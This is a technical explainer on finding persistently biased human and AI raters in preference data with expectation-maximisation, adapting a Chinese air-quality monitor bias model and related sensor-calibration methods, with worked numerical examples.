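# Finding Raters with Persistent Bias in AI Feedback Data by Latent-State Estimation

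## Persistent bias, random error and the hidden true value

Developers use ratings to train language models towards the answers that raters prefer and to test the finished models. A rater may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model or reward model that does the rating. Some raters have a persistent bias, an error that keeps its direction and size across their labels. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists the usual patterns in AI judges: some are lenient and others strict, they compress the middle of the scoring scale, and they may give extra credit for wordiness. Random error, by contrast, changes independently from one label to the next.

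Latent-state estimation is a way to look for persistent bias without an answer key. It treats the true value of each rated item as hidden, estimates it from all the labels together, and compares each rater's labels with the estimates. Environmental statisticians have used it to find air-quality monitors whose readings are consistently too low.

### From ratings to a training signal

The standard way to train a model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like an answer. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring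 answers become more likely.

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Raters often answer on a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training often uses only which response they preferred. Some datasets start from scores instead. UltraFeedback, a large public set of AI ratings, is converted to pairs by matching the top-scored response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. A rater who adds a point to every score does little harm to these pairs if the same rater scored both responses, because the order stays the same, but a rater who adds a point only to long responses can reverse the order.

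To turn choices into numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward r, which nobody observes directly, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With equal rewards, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. A reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs the reward r for a prompt and a response. Training minimises −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over the pairs.

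Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The last step of RLHF maximises expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before preference training. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, go through the algebra. The problem has an exact solution, in which the trained model π gives a response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

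r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

and the prompt term cancels in the gap between two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly, so that the recorded choices become likely.

Neither method models the rater. Ferrara and colleagues point out that both inherit the Bradley-Terry assumption that a comparison measures the difference in quality with noise but without bias, so anything raters consistently favour counts as quality. In their test with planted biases, a small model signed its answers with women's and men's names about equally often before DPO, and afterwards put 96% of the probability on women's names.

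A small bias in the labels can grow during training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a hypothetical case in which stressful working conditions affect a fifth of the labels and raise the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. Over the whole dataset, this shifts an even choice to 53 to 47. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward gap of 0.12, and at the ideal optimum the odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of exp(0.12/β), or about 3.3 if β is 0.1. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in a real RLHF system.

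### What averaging removes

Suppose n raters score a response whose true quality is t. Each reports t + b + e, where b is a bias they all share and e is a random error with mean zero and variance σ², independent from rater to rater. The average of the n scores misses t by b plus the average of the random errors. Square that and take the expectation. The cross term vanishes, because the random errors have mean zero, and what remains is

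expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

If raters on a ten-point scale share a bias of half a point and have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, the average of four raters' scores has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25. With four hundred raters, it is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The extra raters remove 99% of the random part but none of the bias. They also make the average look more reliable than it is, because the standard error falls from 1 to 0.1. With four hundred raters, a 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.2 either side of the average, so it will nearly always exclude the true value.

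Raters also differ from one another. Let each have a personal offset on top of the shared bias, with mean zero and variance τ² across the pool, and let each score the response m times. The expected squared error becomes

b² + τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

Adding raters reduces the effect of personal offsets, but collecting more labels from the same raters does not. This matters for AI judges because developers can easily query the same model again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten repeat ratings by one model on the VerifyBench benchmark were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. If repeats have correlation ρ, then N of them are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ratings, which never exceeds 1/ρ. For the model with the most correlated repeats, going from ten ratings to twenty raised this number from 1.116 to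 1.123.

### Why agreement misses a shared bias

Teams that collect labels commonly check quality by measuring how well the raters agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this, is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The formula doesn't include the true answer, and kappa will tend to rise if all the raters start picking the longer response whenever they are unsure. Correlation between two raters' scores also misses any constant offset, because the calculation subtracts each rater's own average. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes this explicit for panels of AI judges. It splits a panel's error into the squared average miss and the variation around that average, and its measure of what the judges have in common covers only the variation.

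Raters often make errors together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that were all right on 290 items and all wrong on 51, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Wrongly answering "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the confusions on the items they all got wrong, although contradictions were only 16.5% of the correct labels.

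Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their main bank of ten AI judges provides about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. They needed trusted labels for this estimate because votes alone do not show which judges erred together unless the right answer is known.

Removing raters who disagree with the majority can therefore backfire, because when most of the pool shares a bias, the dissenter may be the accurate one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise a related worry that agreement-based quality control leaves in place any bias that raters pick up from shared working conditions.

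### Storing the rater with the label

Biases that differ between raters are easier to detect, but only if each label identifies its rater. An analyst can then estimate a rater's offset by averaging the difference between that rater's labels and the best guess at the truth over every item the rater judged. This can't be done with a file of majority votes or anonymous votes. In an anonymous file, repeated three-to-one splits look the same whether the dissenter is always the same person or a different person each time.

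The method of Ferrara and colleagues fits one bias parameter per annotator when the data include annotator identities, but only one for the whole pool when they don't. They describe MultiPref as one of the few public preference corpora that keep identities. After they removed ties, it had 30,847 judgments on 10,461 comparisons, each assigned to four of the 227 annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the same corpus to estimate each annotator's reliability, finds a tail of unreliable raters, and gives their labels less weight. But a single reliability score does not distinguish a careless rater from a persistently biased one.

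According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets open to analysis do not reliably include rater identities. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The proportion of human to AI labels used to train the latest models is not public either.

A model name alone is probably not enough to identify an AI judge. Hossain and colleagues count one model under two prompt styles as two judges, and it seems sensible to give each new model version a separate identity as well. Identifying human raters reduces their privacy, and Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating both the identifiers and the resulting bias estimates as personal data.

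### Estimating the truth and the biases together

A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model includes but nobody observes. Here it is the true value of each item. Ordinary RLHF already relies on a similar hidden value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the assumptions: each person holds a preference, the labelling task captures it, and combining the labels recovers a true signal when people disagree. These assumptions hold better for some tasks than others, and they hold poorly when raters have different values. Even so, the model needs some true value, because bias is defined as a departure from it.

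An analyst could work out each rater's bias from the true values, or estimate the true values by correcting the labels for known biases and averaging them, but the labels are all the analyst has. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess at the raters' parameters and improves it by alternating two steps. The E-step uses the current parameter estimates to calculate a probability distribution for each hidden value. The M-step re-estimates the parameters to fit the labels, weighting each possible hidden value by its probability. The steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

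In a toy example, three raters give one response scores of 6, 6 and 9 and another response scores of 3, 4 and 5. The first pass starts from the assumption that no rater has an offset and all three are equally noisy. With no prior information about quality, the E-step centres the hidden quality of the first response on 7 and that of the second on 4. The M-step then averages each rater's departures from those values, which gives offsets of −1, −0.5 and +1.5, and re-estimates the size of the random error after subtracting the offsets. The next E-step uses corrected scores of 7, 6.5 and 7.5 for the first response and 4, 4.5 and 3.5 for the second, which are much closer together for each response than the original scores.

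Because every rater scored every response, the offsets stop changing after this one pass. When some scores are missing, it usually takes more passes. The method also can't distinguish a bias shared by all raters from a real difference in quality. If all six scores were one point higher, the inferred qualities would rise to 8 and 5, but the offsets would not change.

The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the labels actually observed, for a given choice of parameters. No round of EM lowers it. *A review of Monte Carlo-based versions of the EM algorithm* (2024) calls this somewhat surprising, since the updates never involve computing that likelihood, and gives a short proof:

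- The log-likelihood of the labels equals the log-likelihood of labels and hidden values together, minus the log-likelihood of the hidden values given the labels.
- Average both terms over the distribution from the E-step. The M-step chooses parameters that make the joint term at least as large as before.
- The term with the minus sign cannot grow, because a distribution fits its own draws at least as well, on average, as any other distribution does. The difference therefore never falls.

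EM can still give wrong estimates. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that it may converge to a local maximum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) adds that the guarantee does not ensure convergence to the true parameters. Starting from several different guesses helps with local maxima, but not with a wrong model, such as one that assumes independent errors when the raters share a bias.

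### From pollution monitors to raters

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019) built the station model in *Bias Detection of PM2.5 Monitor Readings Using Hidden Dynamic Geostatistical Calibration Model* to find fine-particle pollution monitors with constantly biased readings, and estimated it by EM. Their paper does not mention AI, and no published study appears to have fitted their model to AI feedback. The argument for applying it there is that in both settings several monitors or raters report imperfectly on a hidden true value, and part of each one's error persists.

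Related work makes the idea more plausible. *Quality of Information in Mobile Crowdsensing* (2017) surveys systems that gather observations from people and their phones, and finds that most methods for separating true reports from false ones used EM to estimate each source's reliability. For AI feedback, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each pair has a latent true preference and uses EM to estimate, for each annotator, the probability of each label given each possible true preference.

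*An offset–drift Kalman filter for continuous emotion recognition and annotation* (Dong and Zareei, 2026) comes closest in form to the station model. It treats a predictor's error as a constant offset plus a slow drift and tracks both with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of a hidden state as new observations arrive. But the predictor rates emotion in recorded speech, occasional human reviews supply the corrections, and the paper fits the parameters by maximising the likelihood directly, without EM.

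The two settings also differ in ways that affect the mathematics. Analysts can check a monitor's reading against nearby monitors and against the same monitor an hour earlier, because pollution varies smoothly over space and time. Rated responses lack this structure, so checking a rater requires several raters to judge the same item. Pollution readings are also numbers on a physical scale, whereas much AI feedback is a category label or a choice between two responses. Each kind of label needs its own version of the model, tested separately.

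## How a pollution network finds stations with biased readings

China has been building a national network of air-quality monitors since 2013. More than 1,500 stations in over 300 cities now report every hour. Readings can go wrong because an instrument fails, staff maintain it badly, or somebody cleans the air around the station with sprinklers or fog guns. When Wang and colleagues did their study, the national monitoring centre still looked for bad data by eye. Their model instead estimates how strongly each station's readings respond to changes in the surrounding pollution. A station is suspect if its estimate stays well below the others'.

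### The station model

The first of the model's two equations describes the reading y at station s in hour t:

y(s,t) = X(s,t)β + α_s z(s,t) + ε(s,t)

The reading is the concentration of PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. The predictors in X(s,t) are the levels of four other pollutants an hour earlier, the weather, and the station's distance from the Taihang Mountains, where polluted air collects. Their weights β are the same for every station.

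The other two terms cover what these predictors don't explain. The latent state z(s,t) is the true pollution after accounting for the predictors, and ε(s,t) is random error with variance σ². The factor α_s is the station's gain, which scales the true signal in the reading. Wang and colleagues expect the gains to be similar if all the instruments work properly.

The second equation describes how the hidden pollution changes:

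z(s,t) = g z(s,t−1) + η(s,t)

Each hour's value is a fraction g of the previous hour's value plus a new term, η. This term has variance 1 at every station, and its correlation between two stations d kilometres apart is exp(−d/θ). With θ = 20 km, the correlation is 0.61 for stations 10 km apart and 0.08 for stations 50 km apart.

### Inferring the pollution and the gains

Wang and colleagues fit the model by EM. The E-step uses the current parameters to estimate the hidden pollution at every station and hour. It runs a Kalman filter forward through the data, then a smoother backward.

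For a single station, the filter starts each hour with a prediction. If the last estimate of z was ẑ with variance P, the predicted value is gẑ and its variance is P⁻ = g²P + 1. The filter then compares the new reading with the reading it predicted and corrects the estimate by a weight K times the difference:

new ẑ = gẑ + K(y − Xβ − α_s gẑ), where K = α_s P⁻ / (α_s² P⁻ + σ²)

Suppose g is 0.9, α_s is 0.5 and σ² is 0.04, and the last estimate was 2 with variance 0.2. The filter predicts a pollution level of 1.8, with variance 1.16, and therefore a reading of 0.9 after subtracting Xβ. If the actual reading after that subtraction is 1.1, K is 1.76 and the new estimate is 1.8 + 1.76 × 0.2 = 2.15. Dividing the reading by α_s would give 2.2. The filter's estimate is slightly lower because some of the 0.2 difference between the actual and predicted readings may be random error.

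The full version estimates all the stations together, so an unexpected reading at one station also shifts the estimates for its neighbours. The smoother then revises each hour's estimate using readings from later hours. A spike that disappears an hour later looks more like an error than one that lasts all afternoon.

The M-step updates the gains. For each station, it regresses the readings, less the effect of the predictors, on the smoothed pollution:

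α_s = Σ_t ẑ(s,t) [y(s,t) − X(s,t)β] / Σ_t [ẑ(s,t)² + P(s,t)]

Without P(s,t), this would be the ordinary slope of a line through the origin. P(s,t) is the remaining uncertainty about the pollution, and it is included because the expected square of an uncertain quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. If the smoothed values are 2, −1 and 1, each with variance 0.1, and the readings are 1, −0.5 and 0.5, the slope is 3/6.3, or about 0.48, compared with 0.5 if the uncertainty is left out.

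Similar formulas update β, σ² and g, while θ requires a numerical search. Wang and colleagues start every gain at 0.5, so no station is initially suspected of bias. They stop updating when neither the parameters nor the likelihood changes much, then calculate standard errors from the curvature of the likelihood.

### What a low gain means

The readings depend on the product of α_s and z, so doubling all the gains and halving the pollution would give the same readings. Fixing the variance of η at 1 sets the scale by convention, so gains can only be compared with one another. Wang and colleagues also standardise all their variables before fitting the model. If every monitor in the province reported 60% of the true concentration, standardising would remove the error completely and the estimated gains would look normal.

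The model has no separate offset for each station, so it has no parameter for the persistent bias of a monitor that always reads 10 micrograms too low. The hidden pollution, z, can't easily absorb the error either, because it keeps returning towards zero. The gain differs from an offset because its effect changes direction with z, which is above zero in some hours and below it in others. A low gain makes the unexplained swings smaller in both directions, so the station reads too low when pollution is worse than the predictors suggest and too high when it is better. This resembles a rater who avoids both ends of the scale, rather than a uniformly strict one, who would need an offset.

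Random error can also raise a station's estimated gain. The model uses one σ² for the whole network, so if one instrument is much noisier than the rest, the model fits the extra variation mainly by giving that instrument a larger gain. A high α_s may therefore indicate an erratic monitor.

The model could estimate a gain from one station alone. Under its assumptions, the covariance between one hour's unexplained reading and the next is α_s² g/(1 − g²), and a long record from a single station is enough to work out both g and the size of α_s. Neighbouring stations make the estimate more precise. But a low gain essentially means that a station's unexplained readings vary less than those of other stations, which is evidence of bias only if the real pollution varies equally everywhere.

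### A simulation with a known answer

Wang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data from nine stations in a three-by-three grid. Eight stations had a gain of 0.8 and one had a gain of 0.5. They put the lower-gain station first in the centre and then in a corner. For each position, they ran the test 1,000 times with 100 time points and 1,000 times with 500.

The method found the odd station in both positions. With 100 time points and the odd station in the centre, its estimated gain averaged 0.522, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.433 and 0.612. The other stations averaged about 0.83, and their 95% ranges all started above 0.71. With 500 time points the ranges narrowed, and the odd station's ran from 0.485 to 0.559.

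Increasing the data fivefold, to 500 time points, barely changed the averages, however. The estimated gain averaged 0.521 for the odd station and about 0.824 for the others, still 3 to 4% too high. Chance does not explain this, because an average over 1,000 runs with a standard deviation of 0.018 has a standard error of only 0.0006. Wang and colleagues describe their estimates as consistent, which means that they should approach the true values as the data grow, but they don't discuss the remaining excess. The ratio between the gains, which is what matters for finding an unusual station, was much more accurate, at 0.63 against a true value of 0.625.

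The test was easy in other ways. The artificial data came from the same equations that the method fitted, and they included no weather, missing readings or offsets. The eight good stations had identical gains. Every run also contained a biased station, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate.

### Thirty-six stations in Hebei

The real data came from Hebei, a heavily industrial province in northern China. Wang and colleagues used hourly readings from 36 stations in eight cities between March 2014 and February 2017. They fitted the model separately to each of the twelve seasons because the weather's effect on pollution changes over the year. They left out any station missing more than 20% of its readings in a season. The typical value of g was 0.94, which means that half of a departure from normal disappears in about 11 hours.

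Wang and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the estimated gains, and it split the stations into two groups. The low-gain group consisted of exactly the seven stations in two cities, three in Cangzhou and four in Langfang. Their gains averaged 0.25 over the twelve seasons, against 0.42 for the other 29 stations. The standard errors were mostly around 0.02, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gap.

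The estimates for single stations are less tidy. The table shows four of them. "Winter 2014" runs from December 2014 to February 2015.

| Season | Cangzhou (site 9) | Hengshui (site 16) | Langfang (site 17) | Baoding (site 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Summer 2014 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 1.83 |
| Autumn 2014 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 1.07 |
| Winter 2014 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
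| Spring 2015 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Summer 2015 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Autumn 2015 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Winter 2015 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Spring 2016 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Summer 2016 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Autumn 2016 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Winter 2016 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Wang and colleagues compare the Cangzhou station with its nearest neighbour in another city, the Hengshui station. They see a large gap from late 2014 onwards and suggest that the Cangzhou readings may have become biased then. But the Cangzhou station's gain averaged 0.24 both in the first three seasons and in the nine that followed. The gap opened because the Hengshui station's average gain rose from 0.24 to 0.36. Each season's fit uses newly standardised data, so the gains alone don't show which station changed.

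The Langfang stations had low gains only in some seasons. In autumn 2015, the three with enough data had gains between 0.42 and 0.48, no lower than those of the six stations in Shijiazhuang, the provincial capital, and gains were back in the normal range the following spring. A fixed instrument fault would not come and go like this. Wang and colleagues note that the gap between a Langfang station and its nearest neighbour in Baoding was widest in the winter heating season, and suggest that the Langfang readings may be biased when pollution is heavy.

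The Baoding station in the table had a gain of 1.83 in summer 2014, more than four times the average for unflagged stations, with a standard error of only 0.012. Two seasons later it had fallen to 0.49. A station in Handan went from 0.42 to 1.22 and back to 0.30 in successive seasons of 2014. Wang and colleagues looked only for low gains and do not discuss these high ones. A noisy instrument or a strong source of pollution nearby seems a more likely cause than a monitor that suddenly magnifies real pollution fourfold. Leaving out every gain above 0.9 lowers the average for the other 29 stations only from 0.42 to about 0.40, so the high values do not explain the low group. But they show that the gain can respond strongly to something other than the bias the method is meant to find.

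### Faulty monitors and different air

The low gains in Cangzhou and Langfang could mean that their monitors under-report, or that PM2.5 really varies less there once the model accounts for the weather and the other pollutants. Stations in one city share the same air and may also share maintenance staff and local officials, so the clear split by city fits either explanation.

Comparing neighbouring stations should help to separate the two, but only if the stations are close together. In spring 2014 the estimated θ was 17 km, which gives stations 50 km apart a correlation of about 0.05. In such a season, stations in other cities provide almost no information about the hour-by-hour pollution in Langfang, so the comparison between cities depends on the assumption that pollution varies equally everywhere.

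The estimated bias of a monitor can depend heavily on which other monitor it is compared with. In northern Italy, many automatic monitors of a type called TEOM were known to read too low. Fassò and Nicolis (2004), in *Modelling dynamics and uncertainty in assessment of quality standards*, estimated an offset and a gain for one of them in Turin. They did this twelve times, each time against a different reference monitor elsewhere in the region, which collects particles on a filter and weighs them. With the reference in Borgaro, close to Turin, the estimated gain was 0.58 and the offset was 22 micrograms per cubic metre. With the reference in Saliceto, the gain was 0.27 and the offset was 41. Only the reference monitor had changed, so most of this range must come from differences between places.

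Fassò and Nicolis could check the results because a reference monitor stood beside the Turin instrument. The calibration based on Borgaro explained 82% of the variation in that monitor's readings, and the one based on Saliceto explained 26%. The usual shortcut of multiplying TEOM readings by 1.3 explained 75%, so calibrating against the distant Saliceto station was worse than applying a fixed factor.

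Zheng, Bergin and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian process regression model*, faced the same problem in Delhi when they calibrated 10 low-cost sensors against 22 official stations. For each sensor they fitted a line that converts its readings into estimates of the true concentration. To imitate a failure, they replaced one sensor's readings with random numbers. Its slope fell to nearly zero and its intercept moved to the city average, which is the best estimate when the readings are useless. The other sensors' lines stayed the same. This pattern makes a broken sensor easy to find, but they assume that a sensor beside a strong local source produces it too. The calibrated values were off by about 50% at the two sites where they could check them, although comparing the sensors' lines still helped to spot faults. The method needs pollution to be fairly uniform across the city, which was not the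 case in Delhi.

Wang and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence from outside their model. The first uses PM10, which includes all particles up to 10 micrometres across and so contains PM2.5. If a PM2.5 monitor reads too low while the PM10 monitor beside it works properly, the ratio of PM2.5 to PM10 should be unusually small. From 8 to 10 February 2016, the ratio was 38% at the Cangzhou station and 70% at its neighbour in Hengshui. On 19 and 20 June 2014, it was 46% at a Langfang station and 69% at its neighbour in Baoding. In both cases, PM10 levels differed less between the two stations than PM2.5 levels did, as they would if a PM2.5 monitor were faulty.

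This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the model. But it covers only five days out of three years, which Wang and colleagues picked after searching the data for suspicious cases. Coarse dust can also lower the ratio when the monitor is working properly. 8 February 2016 was the first day of the Lunar New Year, when fireworks can pollute one town much more than the next. Ratios for all 36 stations over the whole period would be a much stronger test.

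The second piece of evidence is a Peking University report, which found that PM2.5 readings in every season of 2016 were lower at the four Langfang stations than at the two nearest stations in southern Beijing. Cleaner air in Langfang would also produce this difference. The report is not independent of the study, either. It came from the university's Center for Statistical Science and its business school, according to Yicai Global's *Air Pollution in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Region Greatly Eases*, and Wang and colleagues thank the same centre for supporting their work.

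The evidence gives good reason to inspect the monitors in Cangzhou and Langfang, but it doesn't establish that they were biased. Running a trusted instrument beside a few of them for some weeks would probably have shown whether they were.

### Networks with a reference instrument

Earlier models of mixed networks had such instruments built in. Wang and colleagues take their reading of z as the true pollution from Fassò, Cameletti and Nicolis (2007), in *Air quality monitoring using heterogeneous networks*, who studied PM10 in the Po Valley. The working paper that preceded it, Fassò, Cameletti and Nicolis (2005), in *A Statistical Approach to Heterogeneous Monitoring Networks*, sets out the equations. Leaving aside the spatial details, and with μ as the true level, they are:

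reference reading = μ + error
TEOM reading = offset + gain × μ + error

By assumption, the reference monitors have no offset and a gain of 1. This fixes the zero point and scale of the true level, so the TEOM monitors' offset and gain measure how far they depart from an outside standard. If every TEOM monitor reads 10 micrograms too low, the error will appear in the offset, provided the model describes the differences between places well enough. In the Hebei model, every station has an unknown gain and none serves as a standard.

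Fassò and colleagues applied the model to a year of daily data from 17 reference monitors and two TEOM monitors in the Piedmont region, holding out one reference monitor to check the results. The model fitted better with a constant offset than with one that changed over time, which surprised them because TEOM errors often depend on temperature. Cocchi, Greco and Trivisano (2006), in *Displaced calibration of PM10 measurements using spatio-temporal models*, built a Bayesian model for the same purpose that also uses information from reference monitors at other sites.

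*Unified calibration and spatial mapping of fine particulate matter data* (Heffernan, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) applies such a model in Baltimore, combining two networks of about 45 and 30 low-cost sensors with only one official monitor. Each network has its own offset and gain, which can vary with conditions such as the weather. Standard practice is to estimate them in advance from sensors that stand beside an official monitor for a long time. The model then holds these estimates fixed while it infers the true pollution across the city.

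This approach uses one calibration for all the sensors in a network, which makes it more stable but less detailed. The model corrects a fault common to the whole product line but has no parameter for a single bad device. The Hebei model has a gain for each station but cannot detect an error they all share. An analyst with several copies of the same AI judge must similarly choose between one set of bias parameters for all of them and a separate set for each copy or prompt.

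The Baltimore study also had to deal with uneven sensor placement. Residents buy and install the sensors in one network, PurpleAir, and these cluster in the centre and north of the city. The network's average can therefore misrepresent Baltimore even if every sensor is accurate. Similarly, if some raters choose easier or better items, their high average scores may look like leniency.

### Estimating a constant offset in target tracking

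The Hebei model estimates gains without offsets. Engineers who track moving objects have used EM for the opposite case, in which each sensor adds a constant error to its measurements. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Performance analysis of two EM-based measurement bias estimation processes for tracking systems*, consider fixed sensors that measure how long a signal takes to arrive from a target. The latent state is the target's position and velocity. With h_i(x) for the measurement that sensor i would make without error when the target is in state x, their simpler model is:

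y_i(t) = h_i(x(t)) + b_i + random error

The E-step infers the target's path with a Kalman filter and smoother adapted to curved relationships. The M-step then sets each offset to the sensor's average miss, as in the earlier example with three raters:

b_i = average over t of [y_i(t) − h_i(x̂(t))]

The same step re-estimates the variance of the random error.

Lu and colleagues' second model lets a sensor's bias fluctuate from moment to moment around a constant mean and estimates how much it varies. They prove that, as EM continues, the estimated variance of the bias shrinks to zero and the estimated variance of the random error grows to the sum of the two variances. In their simulations, the true variances were 25 for the bias and 100 for the random error, and the estimates approached 0 and 125. EM therefore recovered the constant part of the bias and counted the fluctuations as random error.

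The simpler model, which estimates one constant bias for each sensor rather than a separate one at each moment, gave more accurate offsets and needed about 14 rounds of EM on average, compared with 538 for the other model. Unless there is good evidence that a bias changes over time, estimating a single constant for each sensor or rater seems the better starting point.

For their convergence result, Lu and colleagues make the strong assumption that there are many measurements and that EM starts close enough to the global maximum of the likelihood to reach it rather than a local one. In their simulations, they started the bias estimates at 45, when the true averages were 35 and 40.

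Unlike ratings, tracking data can also reveal an error that all the sensors share, because the sensors' positions are known and their distances to the target have to be consistent with one another. If four sensors surround a target and all overstate its distance by 40 metres, no position agrees with all four measurements.

Even with help from geometry, engineers usually want a reference, such as a target at a known position. Syldatk (2013), in *On Calibration of Ground Sensor Networks*, writes that finding the biases requires such targets in most cases. When there are none, Syldatk uses passing objects, such as a car in range of a network of microphones, and treats their positions as the latent state in EM. Ground networks often collect too few measurements to determine all the biases this way, so Syldatk adds other information. One version of the method assumes that vehicles stay on the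 road, which rules out most of the positions that the sensor readings alone would allow.

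## Estimating rater bias from numerical scores

The station model can describe ratings if raters replace stations, items replace hours, and each item's quality is the hidden state.

| Station model | Rating model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Station | Rater | A station reports every hour, but a rater scores only some items |
| Hour | Item | Items have no natural order |
| True pollution | Quality | All the raters of an item judge the same quality |
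| Weather and other pollutants | Features of the response, such as length | A feature can influence the rater as well as the quality |
| Gain | Gain | None |
| No offset | Offset | Strict and lenient raters require one |
| Link between successive hours | Nothing | One item's scores carry no information about the next item |
| Distance between stations | Nothing | The analyst would have to model how similar the items are |

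Ratings have a big advantage over the Hebei data because several raters can score the same response. Apart from random error, any difference between their scores must come from the raters. Each Hebei station measured its own air, so a low gain could mean either a faulty monitor or steadier pollution.

Rating data also lacks other information that the station data has. A Hebei station could supply about 2,200 readings in a season, while a human rater may score only a handful of items. To make up for the missing links between items, one could assume that similar responses have similar quality, using a measure of the difference between two texts in place of distance in kilometres. This would allow comparisons between raters who scored similar items but no identical ones, but it could also mislead, since two responses can look alike when only one of them is correct.

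If the model uses the same length weight for every rater, it treats any extra credit they all give to long responses as quality. A separate weight for each rater shows which raters reward length more than others do, but not how much credit length deserves.

### The additive model and its EM steps

The simplest version has an offset for each rater and no gains. The score that rater i gives to item j is

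s_ij = q_j + b_i + ε_ij

where q_j is the item's quality, b_i is the rater's offset and ε_ij is random error with variance σ_i². MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration with confidence*, trace this model to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who used it for crop trials in 1940. EM also needs a prior distribution for the hidden qualities, and the usual choice is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance γ².

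The E-step takes the offsets and variances as known. For one item, the log-probability that its quality is q, given its scores, is a constant plus

−(q − μ)²/(2γ²) − Σ_i (s_ij − b_i − q)²/(2σ_i²)

This is a quadratic in q, so the distribution is normal. Setting the derivative to zero gives its mean, and the second derivative gives its variance:

q̂_j = [μ/γ² + Σ_i (s_ij − b_i)/σ_i²] / [1/γ² + Σ_i 1/σ_i²]

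V_j = 1 / [1/γ² + Σ_i 1/σ_i²]

The sums run over the raters who scored item j. The estimate is an average of the corrected scores and the prior mean, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. A rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 therefore gets four times the weight of one whose errors have a standard deviation of 2.

The M-step chooses the offset that minimises the expected squared error over the rater's items. The answer is the rater's average residual:

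b_i = average over j of (s_ij − q̂_j)

The M-step sets the new error variance to the average of (s_ij − q̂_j − b_i)² + V_j. As in the station model, the V_j term accounts for uncertainty about the hidden value. The M-step also resets μ to the average of the q̂_j, and γ² to the average of (q̂_j − μ)² + V_j.

Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, use nearly the same updates for ratings of video quality. They treat each video's quality as an unknown constant, which removes both the prior and V_j. Their starting values match those from a standard International Telecommunication Union procedure, which averages the scores for each video and then each viewer's deviations from those averages. Later rounds of updates give more weight to consistent viewers.

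If we drop V_j and each rater scores an item only once, the estimated qualities can match one rater's corrected scores exactly. That rater's error variance can then shrink to zero, and the likelihood grows without limit. The EM version guards against this by averaging over the possible qualities.

If the qualities of the items are well known, the estimate of rater i's offset has a standard error of about σ_i/√n after n items. For a rater with a random error of 2 points, the standard error is 0.9 points after five items and 0.2 after a hundred.

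### An example with one strict rater

Four raters score items whose true qualities are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Three raters score every item exactly right, and rater D always scores 2 points too low.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters A, B and C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | +0.5 each |
| Rater D | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −1.5 |
| Estimated quality | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | |

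EM starts with offsets of zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume a very wide prior and hold the error variances equal. The E-step sets each item's quality to its average score, and the M-step gives the offsets in the last column. As in the earlier example with three raters, one round is enough because every rater scored every item.

The estimated qualities are all half a point too low and the offsets are all half a point too high. Only the 2-point gap between D and the others is right. More data would not help, because for any constant c

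(q_j − c) + (b_i + c) = q_j + b_i

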